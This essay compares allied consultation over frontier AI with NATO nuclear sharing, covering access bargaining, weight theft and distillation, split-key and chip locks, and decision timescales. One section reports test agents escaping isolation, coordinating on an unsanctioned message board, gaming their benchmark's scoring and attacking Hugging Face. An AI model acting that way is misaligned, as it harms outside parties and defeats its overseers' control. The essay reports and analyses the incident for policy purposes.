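Washington can ask for something in return for access to a model, and the request need not concern AI. The clearest example predates the June directive. Britain and the United States had agreed a Technology Prosperity Deal, which included building data centres. In December 2025 the American side brought food safety standards into the negotiations, as the policy analyst Anton Leicht recalled in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI. British officials trying to secure computing power therefore also had to consider what food British shops could sell. OpenAI later pulled back from its part of the deal, citing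 copyright rules and energy prices.

Allies can also start the bargaining themselves. Chatham House suggests that countries seeking access could offer companies public data, energy or preferential treatment. It warns, however, that closer alignment would not guarantee them the most advanced models in a crisis.

No such offer from the G7 summit in June is public. The Jerusalem Post reports that leaders and officials discussed the "trusted partners" idea mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. One diplomat said the partners might be countries or companies. A scheme for countries would give governments a status they could use in later talks, while one for companies would leave each firm to make its own arrangements.

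Eleven days after the dinner, Lutnick used the same words for a different group. In a letter to Anthropic, he allowed "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American institutions, to use Mythos 5 (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). The letter also covered those institutions' foreign employees, so a German engineer at an American bank on the list could use the model even though a German ministry could not.

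*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) says Trump arrived at NATO's 7–8 July summit in Ankara with "unusual leverage" because Washington decided which allies could use the best AI models. Stanciuc expected the official proceedings to barely mention the subject. *Inside the NATO Summit in Ankara* (Tabatabai, 2026) reports that European security and defence spending dominated, and that leaders announced a $50 billion effort to strengthen their defence industries. Several countries signed deals with American companies at an industry forum there (Steptoe, *NATO's 2026 Ankara Summit Projects Conflict Rather Than Unity*, 2026). Some may have hoped their purchases would help them get access to AI, but no public evidence connects the two.

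The NATO summit showed how readily this administration links separate issues. Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Ankara* (2026) reports that Trump ordered a halt to all trade with Spain because it refused to meet the new spending target and was reluctant to support the war with Iran. The Pentagon had already announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe that would consider, among other things, whether allies gave the United States full use of their bases and airspace (PBS's *What to know about NATO's summit in Turkey*). An ally that depends on American AI models has to assume that a dispute over bases could affect its access to them.

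If access depends on bargaining, that could also change which allies Washington listens to. The 1968 rule gave special weight to the views of the countries most affected by a nuclear strike. With bargaining, the countries with the most to offer will have the most influence, and they may not be the ones most at risk.

### Whether customers protect allies

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks trade can make allies safer. He proposes that a country give an AI company something the company needs, such as data centres, in return for a written promise to supply the same models there as in the American market. If Washington then tried to restrict exports, the company would face breaking its contracts and losing what it had invested abroad, so it and its suppliers would lobby for an exemption. Leicht believes a modest incentive would often be enough, because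 officials grant narrow exemptions for allies fairly readily.

He adds in *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how allies should buy AI, that a complete cut-off would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. He distinguishes this from two milder dangers, rising prices and a supplier that keeps scarce computing power for its own market. Buying from several companies helps with both, but customers can't stockpile AI as they can oil.

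Some events of 2026 support him. In early June, about a month after the White House objected to adding 70 more organisations, Anthropic added about 150. OpenAI's offer to the Commission also gave Anthropic a reason to act, although the Commission was already in talks with Anthropic. Customers also got more of a hearing. Anthropic's officials could not attend a European Parliament committee meeting in early May, but in July one of its technical staff answered members' questions about security (IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*).

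The June directive is harder to reconcile with his argument. Anthropic's partners in more than 15 countries did not prevent the order, and one of them may have helped cause it. Semafor reports American concern that Mythos had reached partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. Having more foreign customers gives more companies a reason to lobby, but it also makes it more likely that officials in Washington will distrust one of them.

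In an interview given while Fable was still offline, Leicht called the episode a "red herring". He said allies were being treated no worse than Americans, since nobody in any country could use Fable. But the order itself applied only to foreigners. If companies learn to check users' nationality in real time, a similar order could cut off allies while American customers keep their access.

When access returned, Mythos was at first available only to American organisations, while Fable was available everywhere immediately. This fits Leicht's earlier expectation that commercial pressure would work best for models on open sale. For programmes like Glasswing, he thought allies would also need to meet shared security standards, including scrutiny of their companies' links to China.

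ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic offered it. By then the agency already had two OpenAI models, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). Having a second supplier protected ENISA better than any publicly known lobbying did.

OpenAI's arrangement with NATO shows how little revenue one ally may bring. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that the alliance has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. At Anthropic's list price for Mythos 5.2, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, that would cost between $2.4 million and $12 million, depending on the mix. OpenAI may charge NATO a very different price, but a company is unlikely to risk a dispute with its own government over a customer of that size. Ukraine has even less commercial influence.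 Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids*, reports that OpenAI pledged it more than $1 billion in subsidised tools and resources, and a company loses little income when it stops serving a user it subsidises.

NATO and its members benefit from these purchases. Zorz reports that national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland also have access to OpenAI's programme. ENISA and the EU's computer emergency team used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. Polish researchers helped find six vulnerabilities in widely used network equipment, and the manufacturer fixed them. An ally worried about abandonment has good reason to want more of this access.

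A company that lobbies for its foreign customers wants to keep selling to them. It has no comparable reason to ask that allies be heard on how the American military uses the same model, and the Pentagon is also a customer. Commercial ties may therefore preserve an ally's access to a model without giving the ally any say in that military use.

### Money in nuclear sharing

Nuclear sharing had a commercial side too, so the contrast with AI is real but easy to exaggerate. Allies that agreed to deliver American bombs needed aircraft to carry them, and often bought American ones. West Germany's air force flew the F-104G Starfighter in that role in the 1960s, and in 2022 Germany chose the F-35 to replace its ageing Tornados in the same role. Washington has also used access to the F-35 as leverage. It removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, and Turkey was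 still trying to get the aircraft at the Ankara summit.

Allies have long linked commerce and security in their bargaining. West Germany bought American arms to offset the cost of keeping American troops on its soil. In September 1966 Chancellor Ludwig Erhard went to Washington to ask for relief from those payments, and President Lyndon Johnson largely refused. The allies founded the Nuclear Planning Group less than three months later.

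None of these sales depended on a decision to fire, so ministers could discuss nuclear release without affecting anyone's income. With AI, allies most want a say in decisions that also affect sales, such as whether to delay a model release or restrict a use.

Civil nuclear exports offer a closer parallel. American companies sold power reactors to Europe and Japan, where local firms hoped to compete. During the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German industry feared that international inspectors would take its commercial secrets while the nuclear powers' own plants went uninspected. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear facilities to the same inspectors, except those with direct national security significance. Governments could handle commercial secrecy in AI similarly, by asking Mistral and other allied developers to disclose as much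 about their models as the American companies do.

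## Weights that can be copied

Inspectors at a nuclear plant measure its uranium and plutonium and can often tell if some has gone missing. Warheads are easier to track because each is a single heavy object that a guard can count. American troops kept custody of US warheads in Europe, which meant they physically controlled the weapons and decided who could get near them. An ally that took part in a decision about those weapons could assume the decision covered all of them.

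The weights of an AI model are a file. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and that each takes up one byte of storage:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 trillion bits

A fast office connection carries 10 gigabits, or 10 billion bits, per second, so it could send the model's 8 trillion bits out of the building in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. A connection a tenth as fast would take a little over two hours. The model would also fit on a one-terabyte portable drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

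A company can slow a thief down by limiting how much data leaves its servers. To make the same copy take a year, it would have to hold outgoing traffic to about 254,000 bits per second. But a company that sells its model's answers has to send out a lot of data. A million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, is 32 million bits per second. A thief who could add the same amount of traffic unnoticed would have the weights in under three days.

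A copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original, which stays where it was, so the owner may not know that the weights have been copied. Outsiders have even less evidence. *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, from Help Net Security, contrasts this with the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but model weights give off no physical signal of this kind.

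### Four ways a capability spreads

| Way | What the recipient gets | Would the lead state know? | When allies could usefully be heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The weights | Perhaps not | Before the theft, on how to guard the model |
| Sharing with an ally | The weights, or a locked copy | Yes | Before the transfer |
| Publication | The weights, for anyone | Yes | Before publication |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | Sometimes, from patterns of use | While the model is on sale |

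In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of security against the theft of model weights. They considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state agencies and found 38 distinct ways to attack, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the fifth level as one that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

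The leading companies are well short of that. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level three, which should keep out criminal gangs but not skilled government hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Those sources are anonymous, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places frontier companies at roughly level three. It describes a breach in April, when a contractor's access let unauthorised people use Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing began, though using the model is much less serious than taking its weights.

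Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that AI companies have recruited former intelligence staff to improve their security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. She also warns that a thief could take a model that its developer is still using only internally. Another government might then have the model before allies knew it existed.

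Tighter security also has drawbacks for allies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether tight security is harmful because it limits what other countries can see. Many AI companies also employ people with strong ties abroad. Stricter rules on who may access a model could shut out not only spies but also the British officials who test the model.

**Sharing with an ally.** Allies now use American frontier models mostly by sending requests to a company's servers, and Washington or the company can cut off that access. Handing over the weights would give an ally much firmer access, but the United States could not reliably take them back. By contrast, when it removed its last nuclear warheads from Canada in 1984, Canada had none left. An ally could delete its copy of a model and show inspectors the empty disk, but it could not prove that nobody had made another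 copy.

Companies have already lost control of weights they meant to share narrowly. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Governments guard secrets better than most customers do, but every recipient adds risk. If each holder had a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of nine holders would lose them would be about 17 per cent. For this reason, Forethought suggests in discussing its Intelsat proposal that members could receive only encrypted pieces of the weights.

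Some developers put their weights online for anyone to download. American companies have done this with some models, but Chinese companies have embraced it, and researchers say it is helping China catch up with the United States (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts AI models, which spread at little cost once their weights are out, with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure.

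Publishing a model's weights helps an ally that fears abandonment, because nobody can switch off a model that the ally runs on its own computers. It also removes the last chance to object for any ally that fears misuse. The same government may welcome one release and oppose another, depending on whether the model is better at defending networks or attacking them.

A developer can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The technique is common and legitimate, but most leading American companies forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies believe that the companies extracted billions of tokens from American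 models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, saving time and money. They also describe a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from.

Distillation moves far less data than stealing the weights. A billion tokens of text take up about four gigabytes, or 0.4 per cent of the terabyte in the earlier example. At Anthropic's list price of $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, they would cost $40,000. The recipient still has to train its own model and does not get all of the original's capabilities.

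In the advisory, the agencies accuse Moonshot of extracting a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. This is awkward for Washington because Fable was one of the two models covered by the June directive, and it had been on the market for less than three months when the agencies published their accusation. A ban on foreign users would have made extraction harder, but the grey market exists to get around such restrictions.

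The agencies' account has some weaknesses. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure how much it matters to Chinese AI as a whole. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. They may have meant later updates to the Chinese models, but the advisory does not explain the discrepancy. China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the year, according to TechRadar.

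It is also unclear how much a distilled model is worth. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that its abilities may not last as companies get better at blocking distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Blocking may not be enough, however. Direct extraction may be fairly simple to stop, but developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

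The advisory gives allies two reasons to want a say. The agencies call for sharing information with allied nations, whose cloud companies and resellers may be carrying some of the traffic. The agencies also recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to users they suspect of distillation. A research institute in an allied country that sends unusually many requests might come under suspicion and receive worse answers without knowing it.

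### What copying does to consultation

Suppose the United States and its allies agree to hold back a new model for 90 days because it is very good at finding flaws in software. In the second week, a hostile state steals the weights. That state can now search allied networks for weaknesses with a model that most of their defenders do not have. The agreement binds only the governments that made it, and keeping to it now endangers them.

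The allies could agree that the delay ends as soon as anyone else obtains the model. But evidence of a theft would probably come from American intelligence or the company, so the allies would rely on the lead state to tell them when its own promise had lapsed, much as they did under the Athens Guidelines.

Copying weakens consultation less when allies are consulted about how the lead state uses its own model. NATO's discussions never bound the Soviet Union, which had thousands of warheads, but West Germany still wanted to be heard about American weapons landing on its territory. Similarly, an American promise not to let AI choose human targets would be worth having even if China held an identical model. The United States might find the promise harder to keep if China made no such promise, but that pressure comes from rivalry and would exist without copying.

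Copying therefore mainly harms agreements about who gets a capability and when. It also weakens any arrangement that would let an ally block American use, because the ally has to know that the copy it can block is the only one. The ally has to trust the company and the American government about backups, test versions and copies in other data centres.

### A key split among five governments

Some proposals try to restore custody with cryptography. A company encrypts the weights so that they can't be used without a key, and several governments share control of the key. The plan William MacAskill wrote for Forethought works this way, and a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing.

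Suppose five governments each hold a share and any three can unlock the weights. The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. Let the key be 42. A computer picks two more numbers at random, say 5 and 3, and forms the equation

y = 42 + 5x + 3x²

It gives each government the value of y for a different x:

| Government | A (x = 1) | B (x = 2) | C (x = 3) | D (x = 4) | E (x = 5) |
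|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 50 | 64 | 84 | 110 | 142 |

The key is the value of y when x is zero. If governments A, B and C agree to unlock the weights, they can recover the key by calculating 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84, which is 42. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that two governments that pool their shares learn nothing about the key.

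Any three of the five governments can unlock the file, and any three can prevent the others from unlocking it by refusing. If two governments lost their shares, the other three could still unlock it. But four of the ten possible groups of three exclude the United States, so three allies could unlock an American model against Washington's wishes. MacAskill's version would also allow this, since six of the nine founding states would be enough and the United States is only one of them. Washington would probably insist that its own share always be required.

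Under this scheme, someone who steals the encrypted copy gets nothing useful, and a government that wants to use it has to persuade two others first.

Splitting the key between governments does not protect a copy that is already running. To use the model in the ordinary way, a computer has to put the key together and decrypt the weights, and whoever controls that computer could then save a decrypted copy. Governments would in effect consent once to every later use. When two governments turn their keys to fire a missile, that missile is used up, and they have to consent again to fire another.

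The split key also doesn't restrict the use of retrained models or of copies made before encryption, including any that the company kept. Engineers who trained the first version still have the code, data and experience to train another, and even a small update produces a new file that somebody has to encrypt again. A rival that has distilled the model can run its distilled version without the key.

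Allies could ask for a system in which the full model is never assembled in one place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes several such systems and lists them all as unsolved research problems. In one, each party holds a different part of the model, so nobody can run it alone. In others, computers calculate with encrypted weights, or with weights divided into shares, without revealing them.

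*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simpler variant, in which an internationally monitored data centre runs a small but essential part of the model, such as a single layer. If that centre were in Britain, Britain could stop the model at any time, not just before its first use, which would suit a technology that people use continuously.

This arrangement would slow the model down. A signal takes about 70 milliseconds to travel from the eastern United States to London and back, and a model normally produces one token at a time. Each conversation could therefore run at no more than about 14 tokens per second, though the system could handle many conversations at once. A more basic weakness is that American engineers would see everything they sent to the British layer and everything it returned. With enough examples, they could train a replacement.

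### Locks for warheads and locks for chips

The idea of locking AI has a nuclear precedent. A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from working until someone enters the right code. Designers at Sandia National Laboratories presented a prototype to Congress in 1961. In June 1962, a month after the Athens meeting, President Kennedy ordered the locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe, according to doc.surf's *permissive action link*.

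The locks guarded against terrorists and rogue officers, but also against allies whose forces would deliver some of the weapons. They gave allies no new power to prevent use, because the Americans kept the codes. A lock on an AI model would likewise give control to whoever held the code. If an American company put a locked model in a German data centre, Washington might feel safer about sharing it, but Germany would depend on a model that Washington could turn off.

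The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has examined how far countries might share "Permissive Action Links for AI". According to Hatz's summary of his work, the history of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China suggests that complex technologies are hard to share without close technical cooperation and considerable trust, since each side risks exposing secrets. An ally would have the same problem with a lock on AI chips. To be sure the lock had no back door, the ally's engineers would have to study the design of some of the most valuable chips in the world.

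Model weights are a file, which cannot hold a physical lock, so most proposals put the lock in the chip that runs the model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and a second processor that enforces rules. The chip would encrypt weights before they left it, possibly so that only certain other chips could read them. It could also require a licence that expires. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), chips encrypt a model during training, and an oversight body decides whether to issue a key for using it elsewhere. Belfield describes a similar check before training, in which chips start a large run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature.

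Expiring licences would fix the main weakness of the split key. If the chips needed fresh approval from three of five governments every 30 days, allies could withdraw consent from a model that was already running. But Washington would know that they might be reluctant to do so, because by then hospitals and businesses in their own countries could depend on the model.

Engineers have built parts of a lock that would tie a model's weights to approved hardware. Nvidia's chips for training AI already contained secure cryptographic modules in early 2024, and a demonstration in November 2023 used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict who could run a model (CNAS (2024)). In September 2026 the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for such locks. Pogorelec (2026) reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real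 chips. If an ally wanted a frontier model locked this way today, engineers would therefore still have a good deal of work to do.

The lock would also face an unusually strong attacker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that if only certain chips can decrypt a model, those chips are unlikely to survive physical attacks unless manufacturers harden them substantially. A lock on a warhead had to delay a thief until American troops arrived. Chips meant to restrain the United States would mostly be in American buildings, where engineers could work on them for months without interruption.

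### Holding the hardware instead

Supporters of the nuclear model can answer much of this by pointing out that a thief who steals the weights still has to run them. Running a frontier model for many users requires large data centres, which are expensive, use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. Hatz found several proposals to control advanced chips much as governments control the material for a bomb. On this view, custody is still possible, but governments should guard the computers and worry less about the weights.

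How well this works depends on what the holder wants to do. Suppose each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory. Five chips would hold the terabyte of weights, and a server with eight would leave room for the calculations. A thief could therefore run the model on one machine in an ordinary office. If that server could handle 100 conversations at once, a million simultaneous conversations would need 10,000 servers, or 80,000 chips. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that controlling hardware limits how much work a thief can do with a stolen model but doesn't prevent its use.

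A state that wants AI to process all its intelligence or run much of its economy needs a data centre, which other governments have a reasonable chance of noticing. But AI running on a single server for several months might find a serious flaw in a power grid's software, so guarding hardware gives little protection against that kind of use.

Better software reduces the number of chips a task requires. If the requirement halved every year, the 80,000 chips would become 10,000 after three years and 2,500 after five. Smugglers, who have already taken large numbers of advanced chips into China, would find 2,500 much easier to move. *Mind the Gap* (2024) criticises policies based on computing power for wrongly treating it as a measure of what a model can do. A small distilled model, for example, may inherit abilities that took far more computing power to develop.

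But efficiency gains also help whoever has the most chips. If every chip does twice as much work, the United States and a rival with a tenth as many chips both double their output, and the ratio between them stays the same. Controlling hardware can therefore preserve a lead for longer than it can keep others from gaining a particular dangerous ability. This is more useful to an ally mainly worried about the balance of power with China than to one worried about cyberattacks on its hospitals.

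Guarding hardware also tends to strengthen the lead state's custody, because so many of the computers that run American models are in the United States. Allies have more influence over how chips are made. Belfield suggests that the countries that produce the most advanced chips could together require security features in all of them. They could make joint approval a condition of manufacture, if they were willing to risk a dispute with Washington. The requirement would apply only to new chips, so the United States could keep running its models on the chips it already has.

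## How fast decisions must be made

If chips needed fresh approval every 30 days, allies would have a regular chance to object, but a lot can happen between approvals. Makrehchi argues that because AI spreads easily, governments have to act at "software speed", and that treaty-like methods from arms control may be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI and politics to a scene in *The Lord of the Rings* in which two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a tree-like creature who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

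If this were true of every decision about AI, consulting allies would be hopeless. But people use "speed" for at least three different things:

- how fast a system acts, which for an AI agent may mean a second or less between one step and the next
- how fast an incident spreads, from the first sign of trouble to serious harm
- how fast new capabilities arrive, from one model to a clearly stronger one

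The same model can involve very different timescales. An agent may take a step every second, while the company that built it spends 30 days preparing to launch it.

Consultation is possible only when

time to notice + time to tell allies + time for allies to reply < time before someone has to decide

The left side depends mostly on people. Suppose officials need two hours to understand what has happened and one hour to inform the allies, whose governments then take 21 hours to reply. The total is one day, which is probably optimistic for governments that have not practised. The right side depends on the decision.

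### Slow messages in NATO's exercises

Leaders would have the least time to decide in a surprise nuclear attack. A land-based missile would take around 30 minutes to reach American territory, and one launched from a submarine might take half that. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think this would leave the president under 10 minutes to take in the warning and choose a response. The allies had long accepted that nobody would consult them in that case.

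They expected more time if Soviet forces were breaking through in Germany with conventional weapons. NATO rehearsed this case in its 1975 exercise, WINTEX-75. The commanders for Europe and the Atlantic sent a few warnings and requests for nuclear release to the Defence Planning Committee. The allies' views then went to the nuclear powers by the usual route. In London, a mock cabinet read the messages and sent instructions to the British ambassador.

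American officials were concerned about how long messages took to reach the committee and the capitals. To allow for the delay, commanders were to send a warning, known as a "Whiskey" message, before the request itself, known as a "Romeo" message. The warning let governments start deliberating while the commander was still holding out.

Suppose a message takes four hours to arrive and ministers need eight hours to decide. A commander who sends only a request waits 12 hours. If the commander sends a warning eight hours before the request, ministers finish deliberating as the request arrives, and the commander waits only four hours after sending it. These times are illustrative because *No Annihilation Without Representation* does not give the total number of hours from request to nuclear release.

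Faster communications would have solved only part of the problem. Carne (1968), a RAND analyst, drew on that year's FALLEX 68 exercise in *SACEUR's Selective Release Procedures and Nuclear Policy Decisions* (SACEUR is the Supreme Allied Commander Europe). Carne concluded that NATO had adapted its procedure from the one army units use to request artillery support. A local commander asks for help, and each higher level decides in turn whether the need is real. This works for artillery because the chain is short and everyone in it is close to the battle. A nuclear request also had to go up one level at a time before it reached anyone who could decide.

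When the nuclear request arrived, it also lacked the information national leaders needed about the whole front and their other options. Officers at each level had asked whether the local commander was desperate enough, and staffs had trained to write requests that sounded convincing. Carne wanted commanders to send reports and alternatives upward instead of arguing for a single nuclear option. An ally consulted about AI would need the same kind of information, and a company seeking approval for its own model has a similar reason to argue for one answer.

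The exercises also give little evidence of how long ministers would have taken. A real minister deciding whether to allow nuclear explosions in Germany would probably have needed longer than an official playing one. West Germany sent senior people to WINTEX-75, but its ambassador complained that other countries had not, and he doubted the value of the exercise as a result. An American review of the 1977 exercise found that players tended to skip the "complicated procedures and weighty decisions" involved in getting 15 nations to go to war together. No political authorities took part in ABLE ARCHER 83, which practised the move from conventional to nuclear operations.

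Kamp thinks NATO would now have enough time to consult, because Russia can no longer overrun Western Europe within weeks. Nuclear missiles are no slower than they were in 1975, but the allies have more time because the military balance has changed. The speed of a technology therefore does not by itself determine how long a decision can take. Kamp also warns that NATO's current nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, covers only technical work, such as handling bombs and loading aircraft, and leaves out the political side.

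### The Navier–Stokes proof and the Hugging Face break-in

AI agents can do a great deal of work in a few days. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them worked throughout, they did about 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years.

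An ally could have expressed a view on two human decisions, whether to start the work and whether to publish the result. There was time to consult during the 88 hours but little to discuss, because nobody knew what the agents would find. No ally needed a say over a mathematical proof, but European governments would want one if a company planned to use the same number of agents to look for flaws in the software that runs European power stations. They would want to be consulted before the work began, because less than four days later somebody might have a list of ways to turn off their electricity.

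The other event did cause harm. In July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the test was scored.

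The agents acted too quickly for any committee of ambassadors to follow events as they happened. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had a general method of cheating on the test. They then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in just over five days, or about nine a minute. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor with more computing power, which then assigned jobs to the others.

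But people made several much slower decisions before and after it. The dates in this table come from OpenAI, and the last column is an assessment of what an ally could usefully have been asked or told.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What an ally could have been asked or told |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | That agents had got around their restrictions |
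| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents misusing an internal software store during an ExploitGym test; staff advised that stopping the test was not required | Whether the test should stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the store, and took it offline | That a serious security failure had occurred |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | Whether to resume, and on what conditions |
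| 8 July | Agents reached the internet and began a new message board | Nothing, because OpenAI did not yet know |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nothing, for the same reason |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, told Hugging Face and then told the public | How to limit the damage and what to disclose |

The agents took about three days to get from the internet to the break-in. OpenAI had 14 days between the June alert and the break-in, and did not detect the activity until six days after it was over. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The agents were fast, but people lost most of the time for consultation by not recognising what they were seeing.

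Any duty to consult faces the problem that leaders can hardly warn an ally about a danger they have not recognised. OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. An ally's experts might have noticed the danger if they had seen the same alerts, but a large company's monitoring tools can produce many alerts, most of which may mean nothing.

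Consultation would also have added little once the attack was under way. Any ally would have wanted OpenAI to stop the agents at once, and waiting a day for its answer would have taken about half as long as the whole attack. Consultation is worth the delay when governments may disagree. The decision to resume testing on 7 July was open to such disagreement, since a company keen to measure its new model and a government worried about its own networks might well have weighed the risk differently.

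People took longer to understand the incident than the agents had taken to cause it. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over about two and a half weeks. They had around 1,300 long records of agents' work to examine and had to give much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### Why a model release leaves more time

AI agents' actions and incidents in progress move too fast for consultation, as people often claim about AI in general, but model releases do not. The table compares the time available for several decisions with the one-day consultation assumed earlier.

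| Decision | Time available | Room for a one-day consultation |
|---|---|---|
| How to answer a nuclear attack on the United States | Less than 10 minutes | No |
| Whether an agent should take its next step | About a second | No |
| Whether to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face | Two or three days, if someone notices at the start | Yes, but waiting would do harm |
| Whether to resume testing after a security failure | As long as the company is willing to wait | Yes |
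| Whether to go ahead with a model release | Up to 30 days under the American voluntary framework | Yes |

Those 30 days are 4,320 times as long as the 10 minutes a president might have under nuclear attack. The US government took 12 days to approve a broad launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and could have consulted several allies in that time.

A company can delay a model release because it chooses the date. It would lose money and some of its lead over competitors by waiting, whereas a president who delayed responding to a nuclear attack might be left unable to respond. On timing alone, allies therefore have a better case for being consulted on a model release than they had on many nuclear decisions.

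Some decisions would still be urgent. If attackers already had a model good at finding flaws in software, hospitals and banks might need an equally good one within days. A government might also want to withdraw a model quickly, as Washington did in June. Allies could accept shorter consultation in such emergencies without giving up consultation on ordinary launches.

A larger gap is that a model can do harm before anyone releases it. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Allies with a firm right to 30 days' notice of every release would have heard nothing about it. To cover such models, the consultation period has to begin when a company first uses a new model internally.

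### Whether the longer window will last

The time available to decide on a model release could shrink if AI takes over more of the work of building AI. Anthropic published a warning about this on 4 June 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company thought a breakthrough perhaps two years away could produce a model powerful enough to evade human control entirely.

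The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also expects very rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, all the contributing forecasters predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

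The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. They have just moved their forecast dates a long way and may move them again, in either direction. But an ally planning a consultation agreement would be unwise to assume the present pace will continue, since negotiating the agreement could take a year or more.

Suppose a company now finishes a major new model every 180 days and allies have 30 days to comment on each. If models arrived three times as fast, the interval would fall to 60 days, and the comment period would take up half of it instead of a sixth. At ten times the present pace, the interval would be 18 days, and the company would finish the next model before the allies had replied about the last. Allies could still comment on two models at once, but their advice would often concern a model that the company was about to replace.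 Progress may not speed up that much, because companies would still need chips and time to train each model.

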